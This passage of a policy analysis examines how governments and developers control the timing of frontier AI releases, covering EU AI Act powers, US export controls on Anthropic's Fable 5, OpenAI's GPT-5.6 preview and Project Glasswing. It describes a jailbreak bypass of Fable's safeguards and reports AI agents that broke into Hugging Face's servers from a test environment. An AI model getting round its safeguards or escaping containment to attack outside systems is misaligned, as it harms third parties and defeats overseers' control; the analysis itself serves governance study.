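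A developer that refuses a "request" under the article can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after it has carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would presumably argue in court that taking a product off the market should require at least as much evidence as adding a filter to it. The developer also has a right to be heard first, normally over at least ten working days, although the Commission can move faster in an emergency. If the Commission first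 saw a problem with Heron on launch day, it would probably have to act after the release.

It is less clear whether the Commission could block a first release, and no court has settled the question. Article 93 applies to "providers", and a Commission Q&A defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market. Heron could argue that it is not yet the provider of a model it hasn't released. The Commission could reply that a power to restrict a model's availability would be of little use if every dangerous model had to be put on the market first.

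The EU law has one advantage over the others for institutions that need time. It defines systemic risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety and society, so the Commission could consider that 300 hospitals need four months to install a repair. But a recall from the EU market would leave Heron on sale elsewhere, and an attacker abroad could still use it against a hospital in Lisbon.

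### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission took its first formal step three weeks after enforcement began. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers documents titled "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was also adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

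OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

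Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore think it does not apply. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face.

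The official's reading is appealing because a test that breaks into a stranger's servers is no longer just a test. But under this reading, the law would apply only after containment had failed. If a court accepts it, developers would have a strong reason to secure their test environments, but the Commission would still have no power over whether an ordinary test or internal deployment should begin. If the court rejects it, the Commission could do little about the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened. The answer may also differ between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for unreleased models would be hard to apply to it.

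On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing.

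Virkkunen said that information requests were the first step and that investigations could follow, although Euronews called the inquiry an investigation. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction, and nothing public since then suggests that it has restricted a model, so its strongest powers over timing are untested. Even so, a developer planning a European launch now has to consider what it would say if the AI Office asked for the test results.

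### China and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* come closest to requiring approval before launch. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The algorithm rules allow filing up to ten working days after a service begins, but in practice regulators expect a separate filing for generative AI before public launch. They review the company's materials and test results and can ask for changes. A company that launches before regulators accept its filing risks being ordered to suspend the service.

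The state also sets much of the standard. Its technical requirements call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. These thresholds are more definite than phrases such as "sufficiently minimize". But most of the 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into hospital networks.

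The measures also exempt research and development that involves no service to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without this approval. Because the measures regulate services, it is less clear that they would cover a company that published only a model's weights. China has taken part of the decision about general release away from developers, largely to control the content that services provide to the public, but developers still decide on the earlier stages.

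The United Kingdom has no law specific to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests some of these models before release with the developers' agreement, but it cannot require developers to provide a model or wait for the results. In 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. If Heron were due to launch next week, a British minister could contact the company and the hospitals, but would have no frontier AI law to use to block or delay it.

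General laws can still interrupt a release. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. A few months later, Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by about a month after the Irish data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Both regulators acted on how the company handled personal data and did not have to judge what an attacker could do with the model. Britain's data protection regulator has broadly similar powers to stop unlawful processing.

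## What happened when the US government intervened in release timing?

The United States made the most forceful use of a general law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model three days after releasing it. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order that stated it did not authorise a licensing system for AI models.

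### From voluntary tests to an executive order

The government regularly deals with developers through CAISI, which gets access to models by agreement but has no say over their release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

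NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators can then measure what a model would do for an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement mentions only information sharing and voluntary improvements as responses to alarming findings. CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as working through voluntary agreements.

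Some officials wanted more than this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In early May the options included a formal government review of new models, or first access to them without the power to block release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. PBS reported that Trump declined to sign it on 21 May because he worried about weakening America's lead in technology. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes one other significant change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted.

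Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model exceeds the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

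The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help select "trusted partners" who may use the model before others. Early access can last up to 30 days, counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to those partners, not from the public release, as press reports usually describe it. Suppose Heron's developer plans a restricted release on 1 July and a general release in October. The government could have the model from 1 June, four months before the public. The developer could also offer only five days, and the order does not require it to wait for the government's results before releasing the model.

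The order's ban on licensing is narrow. It provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory system of licences, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't rely on that section to create one, but the order doesn't stop them using powers they have under other laws, and a later clause preserves those powers. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government, so a developer who believed that officials had turned the voluntary framework into a licence could not sue under the order itself.

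Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers.

### Fable 5's first three weeks

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

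Amazon researchers then found a way round the safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

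American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

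The government said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. A Commerce Department spokesman later told reporters that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026).

Officials could have made a better case for switching Fable off. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had described Fable as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too good at finding flaws for general release only two months earlier. Fable's safeguards were therefore the public's main protection from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has bypassed those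 safeguards can't know by the evening whether the method is a minor trick or works for everything. Officials can restore access to the model later, but they might not be able to undo an attack that happens while it stays available.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was minor. The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one specific thing it should have refused, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. As Anthropic understood it, the reported technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has the same weakness.

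Anthropic's later tests support this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and the report could repeat them. The tests show that the bypass, as Amazon used it, gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, which the official would have wanted to know on Friday evening.

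The directive was also a poor match for the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied by cutting off foreigners and leaving the jailbreak open to everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies now need to evaluate whether to have controls on users' nationality. Such controls could let a developer keep its American customers next time, but they would not reduce the risk of those customers misusing the model.

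### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, while Fable was still off, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos has the weaker safeguards, but the government could approve each organisation that used it, whereas it could not know who was using Fable. Restoring Mythos also ended two weeks in which defenders had been without a tool that Anthropic had given them to find flaws before attackers did.

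The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export either model or provide it to foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

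The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding more often than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

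Anthropic also published four commitments, some of which continued existing work:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
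- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

It is hard to tell which of these changes satisfied the government. If officials worried only about Amazon's technique, the classifier addressed it, but 18 days was a long time to withhold a model from hundreds of millions of people over one filter. If they worried that Fable's safeguards might fail in other ways, that filter did little to reassure them, and the promise of closer cooperation probably mattered more. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but this doesn't settle the question because a tester could not measure such alignment.

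The government had also helped to test Fable before its release. CAISI's agreements do not protect a developer from a surprise three days after launch, though a developer might reasonably expect such a test to do so. No pre-release test could have ruled out another bypass, either. The problem was that the two sides had not agreed beforehand on how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act.

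Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on added ability and low on the range of attacks. Such a scale would at least have given the company and the department specific criteria to debate. But the draft comes from companies whose products it would be used to judge, and a government would still have to decide which score justifies a recall.

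### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to let only a small set of government-approved partners use GPT-5.6 at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff about the limited preview the same day, The Information reported.

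A source told Axios that the officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI's protections were adequate. They did not claim that anyone had broken the model's safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration also believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the technology.

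OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Park's *The Federal Gate* puts the number of partners at about 20 and says their names were not public. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But according to Park, Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give officials a veto over each customer rather than just a right to be informed. The memo is probably more reliable on how the preview worked, because it told employees what to do, whereas the announcement also had to be acceptable to the White House.

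OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but had not put together a complete working attack on its own.

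During the preview, CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light", a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that the companies alone decided on the timing and scope of releases. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which matched Altman's earlier hope of a couple of weeks.

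The thirteen-day delay was modest and gave the government time to test a powerful model before its public release. But the review focused on what customers might do with GPT-5.6. That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Limiting access to approved customers could not have prevented this, because it happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

### What the August framework contains

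The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows its contents only from people who attended meetings about it.

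Those people told Axios, in a report also titled *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release.

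Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, because a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably in the last weeks of training. But it also leaves less time to fix any problems found. If Heron's reviewers discover on day 25 that one attack in five gets past its filters, its developer will already have announced a release date and promised the model to customers. Testing an earlier version would have given the developer more time to fix the problem, but later training might have removed it anyway.

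The framework excludes open models and states that it should not be interpreted as restricting them after release. It therefore leaves out the one kind of release that a developer cannot reverse. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the distinction will become harder to defend if open models approach closed ones in cyber ability. A practical defence of the exclusion is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never going to be the right tool for them. But American companies publish weights too, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

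Officials said they were keeping the framework private for national security and because it would keep changing. National security is a good reason to withhold the benchmark, since a published test would help attackers and developers who wanted to stay just below the threshold, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation of technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Secrecy also makes the framework less useful, because companies that officials had not briefed might stay out of a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

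### Evidence, notice and appeal

The US government acted in June on less evidence than the European Commission would need to ask a developer to reduce a risk. The Commerce Department suspended Fable after learning of Amazon's report, and the White House limited GPT-5.6 because of how capable it was. A low standard isn't necessarily wrong for a short precaution. But the less time there is to gather evidence, the sooner somebody should check whether the suspicion was right. The government didn't set a date for that check in either case, so on 12 June Anthropic didn't know whether it would wait days or months.

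OpenAI had somewhat more notice than Anthropic. It had been showing officials its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before Fable's suspension, and the request came before the public had started to rely on the model. Altman still had only a few days to replace a planned general launch with a preview. Anthropic's customers lost Fable on a Friday evening, after using it for three days.

Neither company had a practical way to appeal. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, so a lawsuit over Fable would have been slow and uncertain, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. OpenAI had received only a request, which imposes no legal duty, so there was no decision for a judge to overturn and no official had to give written reasons. An order, though harsher, is fairer to a developer than a request in this respect.

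The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, which makes some critics suspect retaliation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank hostile to Trump, argues that his record leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, although Anthropic says the model could find the same flaws without any bypass.

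I don't think this shows that the government singled Anthropic out. Bypassing Fable's filters could in principle have exposed much more than bypassing GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 did not have Mythos-level ability behind them. The government also restricted OpenAI within two weeks, and it lifted Fable's controls while its wider dispute with Anthropic continued. But these facts are also consistent with the government treating Anthropic more harshly because it disliked the company, and without published criteria no one can rule that out.

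Unequal treatment can also affect customers. The 20 or so organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview had almost two weeks with a model that their competitors could not buy. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other party's committee. Nobody has reported such favouritism, but a secret list makes it harder to detect.

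### Was it voluntary?

OpenAI's delay was legally voluntary. The order authorised no permits, the White House said the decision was the company's, and nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with a penalty. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in stages because tests can't capture every way people might use it. It was already cooperating with the administration before the Fable directive, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its behaviour.

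The Center for American Progress argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". It says that no single step created a licensing system, but that the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what the government could do, and OpenAI gave way two weeks later. Altman called the limited preview bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. A source who knew of the discussions told Axios that the August framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

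OpenAI did not refuse to delay its release, so its case does not show what would happen to a company that did. The Commerce Department had just pulled a competitor's model without notice, on evidence the competitor considered trivial, and the executive order did not prevent the department from doing so again. OpenAI could still have refused, but few executives in that position would risk a worldwide suspension to avoid a two-week delay.

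The government's leverage depends on how much a company has to lose. It has the most leverage over American developers that sell closed models worldwide and want government contracts. It has less over a developer that intends to publish its weights, because the framework does not cover open models and an export order issued after publication could not retrieve the copies. Its leverage may also weaken over time if the administration never again uses export controls in this way, because the next developer to receive a request may believe the White House when it says the decision is the company's.

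## How would anyone know that institutions are ready?

OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days at the White House's request, but neither said publicly what software maintainers, hospitals or other defenders should have finished by then. A delay helps institutions only if they use the time, and someone has to be able to tell when they are done. The best-documented attempt at this is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, because the company gave defenders the model first and then published counts of the flaws found and fixed.

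### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

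Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview and called it a step up from earlier frontier models in a field that was already improving quickly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

Anthropic was more worried about the model exploiting flaws than finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into working attacks and join them into a complete chain, and that this was one of the main reasons for restricting it. The scarcity of people with that skill had protected a lot of badly maintained software. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to develop an attack overnight and had a working one the next morning.

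Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to keep this ability from criminals, and it expected other companies to build similar models soon. It therefore said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and offered it to defenders through Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. As Just Security noted, no regulator could have required Anthropic to restrict the model or stopped it from releasing the model generally.

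In May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its model, and the European Union wanted the model for its own defence, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It is sensible to choose the first 200 organisations by how many people an attack could affect, but the firm that supplies Heron's 300 hospitals would probably not have qualified. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

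### What defenders fixed, and who ended the wait

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model rated serious. About 91 per cent were real flaws, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

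Repairs to open-source software came much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives a November count that also covers other Claude models.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
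| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 repairs a week. If it stopped reporting new ones, maintainers working at that pace would need nearly four years to repair the rest. That estimate somewhat overstates the danger, because many reports are recent or minor, some will turn out to be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer publishes a repair, even though users still have to install it.

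The main limit on fixing flaws is the number of people available to reproduce each one, write a report and design a repair. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using a weaker model that was already public.

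Anthropic itself decided when the wait was over. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough". The safeguards presumably took more than a week to build, since outsiders had already spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months (nine weeks, counting from 7 April).

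Anthropic's stated test was whether its safeguards could prevent misuse, and it judged them ready. It never said how many flaws defenders had to repair first, or claimed that software maintainers were ready. This is a reasonable approach if the safeguards hold, because criminals using Fable then can't get at its hacking ability, and unrepaired software is no more exposed than before. But the day before the release, Anthropic's own researchers warned that anyone slow to install repairs now faced a much larger threat, and within three days of the release the US government had suspended both Fable and Mythos 5 over a reported bypass.

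### Five things to measure

Institutional readiness has at least five observable parts: how fast defenders repair their systems, whether public evaluators have the staff and tools to test a model, whether a government can lawfully act on the results, how well institutions respond to an incident, and whether insurers or courts make anyone pay for the damage.

For repairs, the useful comparison is between the time defenders need to deliver one and the time attackers need to build an attack from it. Both periods start when the repair becomes public, since attackers can learn from it too. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied 18 repairs to Firefox, which reached users in a new version a median of 19 days after the code became public. Mythos Preview built its first working attack from them in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. On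 a fairly fast Windows update service, a repair takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of devices, and a forced restart comes only on day 11. The model built eight attacks on Windows for about $2,000 each. By comparison, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the repair.

A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection, so a hospital would have more than an hour. But Firefox and Windows are among the easier cases for defenders, because both can update themselves. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial machinery often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the vendor for updates. The Firefox and Windows figures are not a good guide to how long the slowest of the 300 hospitals takes, which is the figure that matters for Heron.

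Public evaluators' capacity is harder to express as one number. CAISI had fewer than 200 staff in May 2026, according to The Next Web, and has done 40-odd evaluations since August 2024, about two a month. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock to take the job, and the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to a company it was fighting. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people, so conflicts like this one could limit whom the government can recruit.

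AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, and its December 2025 trends report drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. Its tools may limit it more than its experience does. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks, and once a model passes an evaluator's hardest test, the evaluator needs a harder one to measure the next model. Time is another limit. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A good measure of capacity would compare the days an evaluator needs for a full test with the days the developer allows.

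The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the broadest measure of legal powers and incident response. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
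| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

More governments can write a standard than can control a deployment or find out what went wrong. That comparison relies on scores for published arrangements, which may look better on paper than in an emergency. The European Union has a reporting duty, for instance, yet its commissioner said she had learned of some incidents from the press. A drill would be more informative, because officials could measure how long they take to learn of a break-in, warn the likely victims and issue an enforceable order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments'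 early actions are at least a year out of step with the technology. That is only his estimate, but a year would be much longer than any delay a developer accepted in 2026.

On courts, the World Internet Conference finds that about a quarter of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm, but none of its 22 indicators covers insurance. Heron's developer could ask the hospitals' insurers whether their policies cover attacks carried out with AI, and whether they plan to raise premiums or exclude such attacks when the model is released. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the hospitals' defences, so their answers would be useful even though they see only part of the risk.

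### The adaptation buffer

Institutions have limited time to improve on these measures, because a restricted release keeps an ability scarce only for a while. The period between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone is called an adaptation buffer. During this period, a few companies control the ability and can offer it to defenders first. For most purposes, the buffer ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

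The lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long institutions have to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag at about four months. For hacking ability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so a plan based on last year's lag would overestimate the time available by two or three months. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

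Other official estimates are longer. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI measured overall ability in five domains, while AISI measured only cyber tasks, so both may be right if hacking skill spreads faster than general ability. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. AISI's range is probably the best one for a cybersecurity decision, though it is based on two models.

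If Heron's developer starts a restricted release and gives defenders what they need on the first day, the outcome depends on how long institutions take to get ready and how soon an open model catches up with Heron.

| Institutions need | Open model follows in 4 months | Open model follows in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| 4 months, like Heron's hospitals | Nothing to spare | 3 months to spare |
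| 12 months | 8 months exposed | 5 months exposed |

If institutions need three months, a restricted release can cover the gap. If they need 12, hospitals would face an equally capable model for at least five of those months, even if the developer kept Heron from the public all year. Waiting would still help because defenders could do the most urgent work first, but repairing half of a hospital's flaws wouldn't halve its risk, since an attacker needs only one of those that remain.

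The other way to close the gap is to shorten the time institutions need. Defenders can start with models that are already public, as the users of Claude Security did. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs as well as find flaws. Hospitals can adopt protections that don't depend on a particular repair, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures take money and staff that a small supplier may not have, and the developer could provide some of both.

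Developers can also affect the length of the buffer. Rivals sometimes train on a leading model's answers (distillation), so withholding the model may slow them down. Theft of the weights could end the buffer immediately. The timing of defenders' access also matters. If Heron's developer uses the model internally for three months before telling anyone, rivals keep developing their own models during that time, but hospitals don't know to prepare.

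On AISI's figures, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Fable's general release in June did not shorten this period, as long as its filters held, because Anthropic still restricted the hacking ability. But by 2 November, near the end of that period, maintainers were known to have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

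### Can institutions ever be ready?

A developer that promised to wait until institutions were ready might never release anything. Software will always have flaws, and each new model finds more of them. Anthropic's list of possible flaws in open-source software grew from about 23,000 in May to almost 38,000 in November. By the time the hospitals have adapted to Heron, its developer will have trained a successor, and the same argument for waiting will apply to that model.

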